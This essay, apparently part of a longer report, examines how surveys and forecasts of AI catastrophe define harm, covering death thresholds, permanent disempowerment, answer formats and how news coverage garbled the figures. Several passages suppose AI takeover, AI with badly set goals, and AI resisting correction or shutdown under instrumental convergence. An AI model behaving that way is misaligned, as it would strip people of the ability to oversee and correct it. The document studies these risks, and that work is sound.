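In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI disasters of different sizes. For the largest, it used almost the same threshold as in 2022, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave separate forecasts for a future in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were:

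| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the 10% for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave without any assumption about speed. Different people were answering a different version of the question, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The fivefold difference between the scenarios is more informative because the same panel forecast both. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first. On that view, survivable disasters make irreversible ones less likely, and someone could reasonably think a survivable disaster is likely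 and an irreversible one is not.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The experts most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, so they considered the smaller disaster 12 to 62 times as likely.

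This is strong evidence that the experts expected most serious AI accidents and attacks to be survivable, but it doesn't show how many people they expected these to kill. The higher threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times the lower one of fifty deaths, which many plane crashes exceed. A respondent who answers 62% and 5% could expect almost all of the smaller disasters to kill a few hundred people, or many of them to kill tens of millions.

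#### A million deaths by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a threshold between those two. In late 2025, its experts divided their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of harm that the risk might cause in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. If nobody took further precautions, the experts' average probability of reaching that level was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

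The 18 risks aren't independent, because one AI-designed pandemic could count under several headings. If they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But even the 21.5% for a single risk looks high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's results. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster would happen by 2031 if it happened by 2050. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives roughly 16%, for an event that needs only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion.

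Part of the difference probably comes from comparing a mean of 21.5% with a median of 62%, and from the five-level format, which may pull unsure answers towards 20%, as in the ESPAI. The top level was also broader than a death toll, because it included a "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The study warns that such examples may not be equally severe, because an authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gives a risk a 10% chance of causing catastrophe could be thinking of an expensive cyberattack or of the end of democracy.

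The level below, "severe", was almost as wide. It ran from about a hundred deaths to a million, so it included both a bad train crash and a pandemic that killed 900,000 people.

### Safety specialists and lost potential

Surveys of people who work on AI safety usually define the harm as a permanent loss to humanity rather than a number of deaths. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked researchers there and at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic groups how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The 44 respondents gave a median of 20% for this happening because humanity does too little technical safety research. They gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% for it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

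Those high numbers concern a different kind of loss. Bensinger later explained that losing one galaxy wouldn't be an existential catastrophe but losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could ever reach clearly would. By that standard, a future in which everyone alive today lives a long and happy life could still count as an existential catastrophe. Probably few ESPAI respondents had anything similar in mind. At least one reader couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant a large fraction of the future's value or just a very large amount.

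The choice of respondents mattered too. The five who said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a median of 70% for misbehaving AI systems, compared with 26% among people who named another employer. A separate survey around the same time got 75 answers from a similar but wider set of organisations. Its question covered extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential due to AI, including through misuse. This should have produced higher numbers than Bensinger's survey, but the median was only 10% and the mean was 23%.

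The answer format may again explain some of that difference. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other team offered a list of percentages, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, and put the low ones first. Respondents could easily conclude from that list that a small probability was the normal answer. The format apparently affected even specialists, but the list of organisations also differed, so nobody can say how much the format contributed.

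In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The wording resembles the ESPAI's direct questions, whose median answers were 5% to 10% in 2023, but it doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and other causes. Most attendees had built careers on the belief that such risks are serious, and one complained that the invitations favoured a particular set of views.

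The respondents' comments are more useful than the median, because a few explained how they had divided the risk. These respondents are some of the best-informed people on the subject, yet they interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another chose not to count a future in which humans as they are today are gone but human preferences still have a major influence. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

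Of the same 59 attendees, 43 wanted more or much more work on preventing people from using AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by the AI systems themselves. If they didn't count a human dictatorship as "permanent human disempowerment", their estimates left out the harm that many of them considered most neglected.

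### What a death toll captures and misses

A death toll gives every respondent the same event to consider, which an adjective such as "extremely bad" does less well. It also makes the forecast checkable, at least in principle, and stops respondents from counting unemployment or misinformation as a catastrophe. When a survey uses two or more thresholds, readers can see whether a group thinks an AI catastrophe would have only a small chance of killing everyone, as with nuclear weapons, or would leave few survivors.

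The cause is harder to define than the number of victims. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the death of 60% of people, and counted AI as responsible if experts believed the deaths wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. Blake pointed out that, as AI spreads into everything, almost any disaster except an asteroid impact could meet that condition. Some of the 2026 forecasters made the same argument, and others rejected it. For those who accept it, the forecast rises as AI becomes more common, even if AI doesn't make the world more dangerous.

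Time limits also cause problems. Blake also asked why an immortal machine that wanted to get rid of humanity would hurry, when it could sterilise people and wait. Deaths would not be unusually high in any five-year period during the first few decades of such a plan.

The most important omission, though, is a loss of control that kills few people or nobody. One AI safety researcher objected that Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. He thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and the machines would keep some humans around, so neither world output nor the population would fall close to the definition's limits. The team had considered including permanent dystopia, but couldn't find criteria for judging whether one had happened. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction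 and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't go extinct. They now gave those futures about a 10% chance. The narrower definition doesn't count such futures as existential catastrophes, so the forecast fell even though this person still expected humanity to lose control in them.

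A survey can set a checkable threshold for some kinds of lost power. The 2026 panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies a published democracy index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that there would be at least four, up from two today. But countries have escaped authoritarian rule many times, and an index rating in 2040 can't show whether they will be able to do so again.

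Thresholds also provide little information about recovery, so the ratio of catastrophe to extinction measures how often people survive but can be a poor guide to how often they recover. A disaster that leaves 10,000 starving survivors isn't extinction under the tournament's definition, even if they all die within a generation without AI playing any further part. A takeover that kills a billion people and permanently subjugates the rest counts the same as a pandemic that kills a billion people and then ends.

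A hypothetical respondent shows how large the difference can be. She sees four ways AI could go badly wrong by 2100, and the table shows where each one counts.

| Future | Her probability | More than 10% die | Extinction | Extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over, kills a third of humanity and rules the rest for good | 3% | Yes | No | Yes |
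| AI takes over for good without killing anyone | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| An AI-designed virus kills a fifth of humanity, and the survivors recover | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Total | 20% | 10% | 2% | 15% |

Her ratio of catastrophe to extinction is 5, between those of the AI experts and the superforecasters in 2022. It correctly implies that she gives humanity a four-in-five chance of surviving a catastrophe if one happens. But three of the eight percentage points she gives to catastrophes with survivors are for futures in which the survivors never regain control. If she raised her probability of a bloodless takeover from 10% to 50%, her answer to a question about extinction or severe disempowerment would rise from 15% to 55%, but the ratio would still be 5.

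## Agreement statements, concern ratings and written answers

Several surveys have asked AI researchers about the dangers of AI without asking for a probability. Respondents instead agreed or disagreed with a statement, rated how much concern a scenario deserved, or wrote down what worried them most. These formats are easier to answer, because few people have a probability of catastrophe in mind, and most respondents were ordinary researchers rather than forecasters or safety specialists. But the results show how many respondents gave each answer, not how likely an outcome is, and each format mixes the severity of the outcome with something else.

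### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI behind chatbots, whether they agreed with about thirty statements. One statement was that it is "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" will lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed.

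The 327 respondents had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The 36% figure excludes people who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. They made up less than 20% of respondents for every statement, so between 29% and 36% of all respondents agreed, or roughly 94 to 118 people. That includes everyone who chose "weakly agree", which respondents were advised to choose if they leaned even slightly towards agreeing.

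Each respondent decides how likely a catastrophe must be to count as "plausible", so two researchers who both see a 2% chance can give opposite answers. The 36% who agreed therefore can't be converted into a probability. The average estimate would be below 0.4% if everyone who agreed saw a 1% chance and everyone else saw none, but above 30% if those who agreed saw a 90% chance. Michael and colleagues warn about vague terms like this one, and suggest treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because respondents may agree with a statement partly to side with the people known for making it.

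The ESPAI gives a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe might have to seem before researchers call it plausible. In its 2022 round, three quarters of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 0%, and 48% gave them at least 10%. If NLP researchers held similar views, at least 12% of them must have seen a chance of 10% or more without agreeing that a catastrophe was plausible, so some people's threshold would be above 10%. The comparison is loose because the ESPAI question assumed HLMI, had no deadline and didn't require the harm to come from an AI's decisions.

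"At least as bad as" sets a minimum severity and no maximum. Estimates of the death toll from an all-out nuclear war range from hundreds of millions to several billion, and most forecasters expect that some people would survive. Researchers should agree with the statement whether they fear that a faulty AI warning system could start such a war or that AI will kill everyone. Anyone who finds extinction through AI decisions plausible this century should agree too, so the 36% is an upper limit on the share who do, at least among those who took a side, and the true share could be far lower. Respondents could also agree without having deaths in mind, since they might count a bloodless but permanent takeover as worse than a nuclear war.

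Some respondents commented that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that the 36% understates how many people are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. The comments, which the paper doesn't count, are also direct evidence about severity, because these researchers expected serious harm but nothing as bad as a nuclear war.

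Others objected to the word "decisions", arguing that every AI decision can be traced to people's choices about training data, design and deployment. A researcher with that view could reject the statement while still expecting a terrible disaster. The wording also seems to leave out cases where terrorists use AI to design a virus, since the AI wouldn't have decided anything.

Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also agreed that NLP research will have a positive impact on the world. These people made up 23% of all respondents. Michael and colleagues suggest that they may expect benefits large enough to outweigh a threat to civilisation. They could also think the catastrophe very unlikely or expect humanity to recover from it, which are quite different beliefs about the risk.

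Respondents' other answers give a small hint about the kind of catastrophe they had in mind. When Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that tend to occur together, belief in a plausible catastrophe featured most strongly in a group they labelled "deep learning pessimism". This group also included the views that most NLP research is dubious science and that work on explaining AI models is on the wrong track. The pattern fits a fear of unreliable systems being trusted with important decisions at least as well as it fits a fear of superintelligence. But this group of views accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and respondents who believed that recent progress leads towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) were also more likely to agree with the catastrophe statement.

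### Ratings of eleven concerns

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated eleven scenarios as deserving no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table follows the order of the chart by Grace and colleagues, from most to least extreme concern. They give percentages in the text for the five scenarios that most often drew substantial or extreme concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
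|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | – |
| A powerful AI with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | – |
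| People spend less time with one another and more with AI | – |
| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | – |
| AI systems with the wrong goals reduce humans' role in decisions | – |
| Automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | – |

Grace and colleagues write that every scenario passed 30%, and the scenario of an AI with wrongly set goals isn't among their top five, so its share must be between 30% and 71%. The two scenarios closest to disempowerment rank ninth and tenth, just below people spending less time together. None of the eleven scenarios mentions extinction.

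Grace and colleagues warn that a scenario may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the ratings don't show which reason applies. Deepfakes were already spreading in 2023, so a respondent could call them an extreme concern without thinking any single one did much damage. The same respondent might choose "a little concern" for a catastrophe that would kill billions, because they put its chance at one in a thousand. The ratings therefore don't show that researchers consider deepfakes worse than a catastrophe caused by AI.

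The scenarios also vary in how much harm they could include. An engineered virus might kill a few hundred people or everyone, so the 73% for dangerous groups combines people who fear an outbreak with people who fear human extinction. The thirty-year limit also leaves little time for the effects of HLMI to count. The same survey's forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, only about six years before the limit.

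*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about concern and severity separately, and the rankings differed. All the experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the next five years. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, and also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest average probability of a catastrophe, but only 21.6% chose it as a top concern, slightly fewer than chose disinformation.

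The experts rated severity only for risks in their own area but chose their top concerns from the whole list, so part of the mismatch may come from them picking risks they had heard a lot about but didn't know well. The mismatch is still good evidence that even specialists' top concerns are a poor substitute for a ranking by severity.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London let respondents answer in their own words instead of giving them scenarios to rate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object that the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their questionnaire also listed possible harms, but the result that drew attention came from the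 open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI preprints, and offered them no payment. About 7,600 started the survey, which matches the paper's reported response rate of 7.6%. The analysis used the 4,260 completed responses with recorded consent, or 4.3% of those invited. Both rates are well below the 15% who took part in the 2023 ESPAI. The sample was broader than the ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. More than three quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

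The open question received 3,718 answers. O'Donovan and colleagues first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drafted 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The table lists the four most common categories and the five most closely related to loss of control over advanced AI.

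| Category | Share of answers | The team's description |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control |
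| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing "catastrophic or irreversible harm" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears about AI being unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning due to automation |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. The category covers any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues don't count extinction separately. Their example, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", includes both a takeover and extinction.

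Whether 3.4% is the right number depends on how the categories are grouped. The shares for all categories add up to about 137%, so many answers belong to more than one. Together, the five categories about advanced AI would cover 4% of answers if they overlapped completely and 12%, more than malicious use, if they never overlapped. O'Donovan and colleagues report elsewhere that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The shares for those four categories add up to about 27%, so they hardly overlapped. With equally little overlap, the five categories about advanced AI would cover about 11% of answers. Some of those answers may not be about catastrophe. The example given under "advanced AI", "I think the most interesting one is AGI", hardly sounds like a worry.

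The categories also sort answers mainly by cause or topic, so severe outcomes can appear in any of them. One respondent in the "environment" category worried that AI's carbon footprint would worsen global warming "to the point society fails". Another, under "impact on jobs", feared mass unemployment from which there might be "no way out". Someone who wrote only that AI could fall into the wrong hands may have been thinking of email scams or of a pandemic. A respondent under "malicious use" was clearer, writing "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and describing people using much less capable AI for their own benefit.

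In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam confirms that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. She was the primary coder and read thousands of the answers, and she acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

### Whether the 3% contradicts the 5%

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", and call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. They say most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Karanam puts it more bluntly under the heading "What worries AI researchers? Not human extinction", where she contrasts the answers with media hype. But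 she adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

This is an accurate description of researchers' main worries. Even if 12% of answers were about advanced AI getting out of hand, most were about something else. The result doesn't depend on disbelief in AGI. Among respondents who considered AGI inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

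A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name something else as their main worry about AI. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with lies, and each of them worried most about the lies. A survey could then accurately report a median of 5% for extinction if it asked for probabilities, and no mentions of extinction if it asked for one main worry.

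The ESPAI shows the same pattern. Of the scenarios in the 2023 survey, false information most often drew substantial or extreme concern, while the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% to 10%, depending on the question. About half of that year's respondents rated the scenarios, and nearly all of those who did also gave probabilities. The two surveys could therefore produce such different headline results even if their respondents were similar and neither sample was biased.

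This reply creates a problem for anyone who relies on the 5%. With more than eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to over 400 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Someone who sincerely believed that and compared risks by expected deaths would struggle to find a bigger worry, yet nearly everyone named one. They may have taken the question to be about AI as it was in 2024, or they may worry most about problems close to their own work. They may have no settled belief about extinction and say 5% only because a survey asks for a number. Or their 5% may mostly reflect a kind of disempowerment that they find much less terrible than extinction. If either of the last two explanations is right, "5% chance of extinction" is a misleading account of what researchers think.

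The written answers also don't settle which risks governments should work on. O'Donovan and colleagues base their advice partly on which harms already concern people, but a harm can be worth preventing even if few people name it first, particularly if it's irreversible. Judging that requires knowing how likely and how bad people think each harm is, and a question about their greatest worry doesn't measure either. O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading too much into the results and expect some self-selection among respondents.

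### How well researchers know the arguments

Researchers can give a probability or a concern rating without knowing why anyone expects AI to cause an irreversible disaster. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. The percentages below show how many respondents had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

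| Idea | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

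Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and some of the others knew a little about it. The abstract overstates the gap by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

Instrumental convergence matters most of the four for severity. It's one of the main arguments for expecting an AI with badly set goals to try to stop people from correcting it, rather than merely malfunction until someone switched it off. A researcher who has never come across the idea could easily imagine a serious but survivable accident. In Field's sample, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 15% of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well.

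Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Part of the correlation probably comes from the AI safety researchers in the sample, about 9% of respondents, who tended to know the terms and to be worried. Field also had participants read a short text, for most of them a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions barely changed. A short text can't teach people a whole subject, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good introduction should have had more effect.

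Two of Field's agreement statements show how little a single statement can reveal. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. In a similar result from the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the 671 people asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently think that the public fears the wrong things, that campaigners exaggerate, and that a 5% chance of disaster is still far too high.

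Field's respondents disagreed about what a catastrophic risk was. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that people wrongly rule it out as impossible, while another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. A third thought people were wrong to expect catastrophe from "rogue AI" rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and growing inequality. That respondent could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks without having extinction in mind.

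## What the answers allow one to infer about the severity of harm

Because 5% is such a common answer in the ESPAI, many researchers probably gave it twice, once for "extremely bad" and once for extinction or severe disempowerment. Suppose a respondent called Nadia did this. Her probabilities for the long-run effect of HLMI were 20% extremely good, 35% on balance good, 20% more or less neutral, 20% on balance bad and 5% extremely bad. For simplicity, suppose also that she is certain HLMI will arrive and thinks no weaker AI could cause extinction or severe disempowerment, so that both questions cover the same futures.

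### Limits on the probability of extinction

Let E be Nadia's probability of extinction and D her probability of severe disempowerment. The two exclude each other, so her answer to the direct question is their sum:

- E + D = 5%
- 0% ≤ E ≤ 5%

Her answer is consistent with every value of E in that range, and the phrase "extremely bad" doesn't narrow it. She presumably counts extinction as extremely bad, since the label gives it as the example, but this only implies E ≤ 5%, which was already known. The category can also include any other outcome she considers extremely bad.

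Two answers reveal more when they differ. If someone consistent gives *a* to "extremely bad" and a higher number *b* to the direct question, then:

- E ≤ *a*
- D ≥ *b* − *a*

A respondent who answers 2% and 20% can put at most 2% on extinction, so they must put at least 18% on disempowerment. But no pair of answers to the ESPAI's questions shows that a respondent gives extinction any probability at all, since even someone who answers 90% to both could have only disempowerment in mind.

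The same inequalities hold for averages. With the 2023 means of 9% and 16.2%, they imply at least 7.2 percentage points for disempowerment if respondents were consistent. The gap shouldn't count as a finding about disempowerment, because it is probably due more to the single answer box than to what respondents believe.

### Three severity distributions behind the same answers

A severity distribution is how a person spreads their probability over harms of different sizes. The table shows three distributions that fit Nadia's answers. Expected deaths are the sum of each future's death toll multiplied by its probability, assuming a world population of about 8.2 billion.

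| Severity distribution | Extinction | Takeover that kills half of humanity | Takeover without deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extinction | 5% | 0% | 0% | 410 million |
| All disempowerment, no deaths | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Mixture | 1% | 1% | 3% | 123 million |

In the mixture, extinction contributes 82 million expected deaths (1% of 8.2 billion) and the violent takeover contributes 41 million (1% of 4.1 billion). These figures are averages over possible futures, not forecasts. In the top row, for example, AI kills everyone in five futures out of 100 and no one in the rest.

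Even if we knew E, we couldn't work out the expected number of deaths. If Nadia put 1% on extinction and 4% on disempowerment, that number could be anything from 82 million, if the disempowerment killed nobody, to almost 410 million, if it left only a few thousand people alive.

Now suppose she also sees a 10% chance that terrorists use HLMI to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors recover. She counts this as half of the 20% she gives to "on balance bad". It adds 82 million expected deaths to each row of the table and accounts for all the expected deaths in the middle row. If she had never thought of such a virus, and had used the whole 20% for a world slightly more unequal than today's, all six of her numbers would be the same, so nobody could tell from her answers whether she had a pandemic in mind.

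Disasters like this could account for most of the deaths a respondent expects. If Nadia's whole 20% were for disasters that kill a quarter of humanity, they would contribute 410 million expected deaths, as many as a 5% chance of extinction. She could also think such disasters are more than 20% likely, because respondents who expect the benefits of HLMI to outweigh the deaths can put them in a neutral or good category.

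### What a count of deaths leaves out

Measured only by expected deaths, a permanent takeover that kills nobody does no harm, even though people would lose the ability to correct anything. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 13 billion people would be born under the machines' rule in its first century. A 5% chance of that is an expected 650 million people, more than the 410 million expected deaths in the top row.

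The loss of political power by 650 million people may be much less severe than 410 million deaths, particularly if those people live comfortably. That depends on how the machines treat them, which is hard to judge when the loss is "permanent". Good treatment in the first century would not guarantee good treatment in the third, because people would have no means of objecting if it got worse.

Counting deaths also understates the harm of extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. He thought most people would believe the opposite. If each war had a 5% probability, the expected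 deaths would be about 410 million for the war that kills everyone and only about 4 million fewer for the other.

### How news reports lost the distinction

Some of the confusion began in the survey paper itself. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues captioned the table of answers to the direct questions as estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction", although the table's first column gives the full wording, which includes disempowerment. In the published version, they write that most participants saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment "across four different questions", but one of those, the five-category question, doesn't mention disempowerment.

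Journalists then dropped more of the wording. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This combines the 5% median from the general version of the direct question with the wording of the version about losing control, which had a median of 10%. Neither version was about extinction alone. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) described "extremely bad" outcomes as an "extinction-level event". Unlike most of the coverage, it kept the condition that AI first surpasses humans and the words "or greater".

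Other reports called the 5% median a mean or an average. Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) quoted the question in full, including disempowerment, but gave 5% as the "mean prediction" for both the general and the 100-year versions, when the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave an "average estimate of 5%" for extinction. A median is a kind of average, but most readers will take "average" to mean the mean.

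The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In fact, 48% was the share of optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, who gave at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, the share was 58%. Gizmodo misreported the same finding, writing that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" probability, when 48% was the share who gave 5% or more.

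Leaving out disempowerment exaggerates the danger, while calling the median a mean understates the average estimate, which was three times as high. An accurate summary is that at least half of the AI researchers asked in 2023 saw a 5% or greater chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

### Why "p(doom)" names no fixed outcome

People in the AI industry often give their estimates as a "p(doom)", or "probability of doom". The term became mainstream in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Hubinger was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused Anthropic of reckless development.

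Hubinger's statement is unusually precise. It specifies a cause, an outcome and a deadline, and readers can't mistake the outcome for a bad pandemic or for disempowerment, such as a comfortable life under machine rule.

The term "doom" has no such precise meaning. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) explains that some people use it for literal extinction, while others also use it for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) defines it as extinction only. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Soares's book, uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", which is close to the ESPAI phrase but doesn't require the outcome to be permanent.

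As a result, different articles can report the same person's estimate as the probability of different outcomes. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades. Shendruk lists his 10–25% under her definition, which covers only extinction. Unless Amodei has given separate estimates for separate outcomes, at least one of these descriptions is wrong.

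The table compares his figure with others that a reader could have come across that autumn.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans die | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | None |
| Amodei, in Scribner's article | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None |
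| Amodei, in the Forecasting Research Institute's article | 25% | Human extinction | "Next few decades" |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2% | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 |
| ESPAI 2023, general version (median) | 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None |

Irving's figure comes from an essay in TIME, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. It is about five times Hubinger's minimum, but the two men may not disagree. If Irving means a 50% chance of extinction once someone builds superintelligent AI, and sees a 30% chance that it is built early enough to kill everyone within ten years, his ten-year figure would be 15%, which fits Hubinger's "over 10%". Amodei and the expert panel could disagree by more than the difference between their numbers, because the panel's 2% covers every AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity,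 not only extinction. But if Amodei's figure includes takeovers that kill few people, the two estimates are partly about different events.

Even an estimate as precise as Hubinger's can quickly lose its details when reported. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits his deadline. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which is about four years away rather than the ten he stated.

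Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" rather than a statistic. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put his own figure at 10–20%, more or less agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. A clear definition makes it possible to tell whether two people are guessing about the same thing, but it doesn't make their guesses more accurate.

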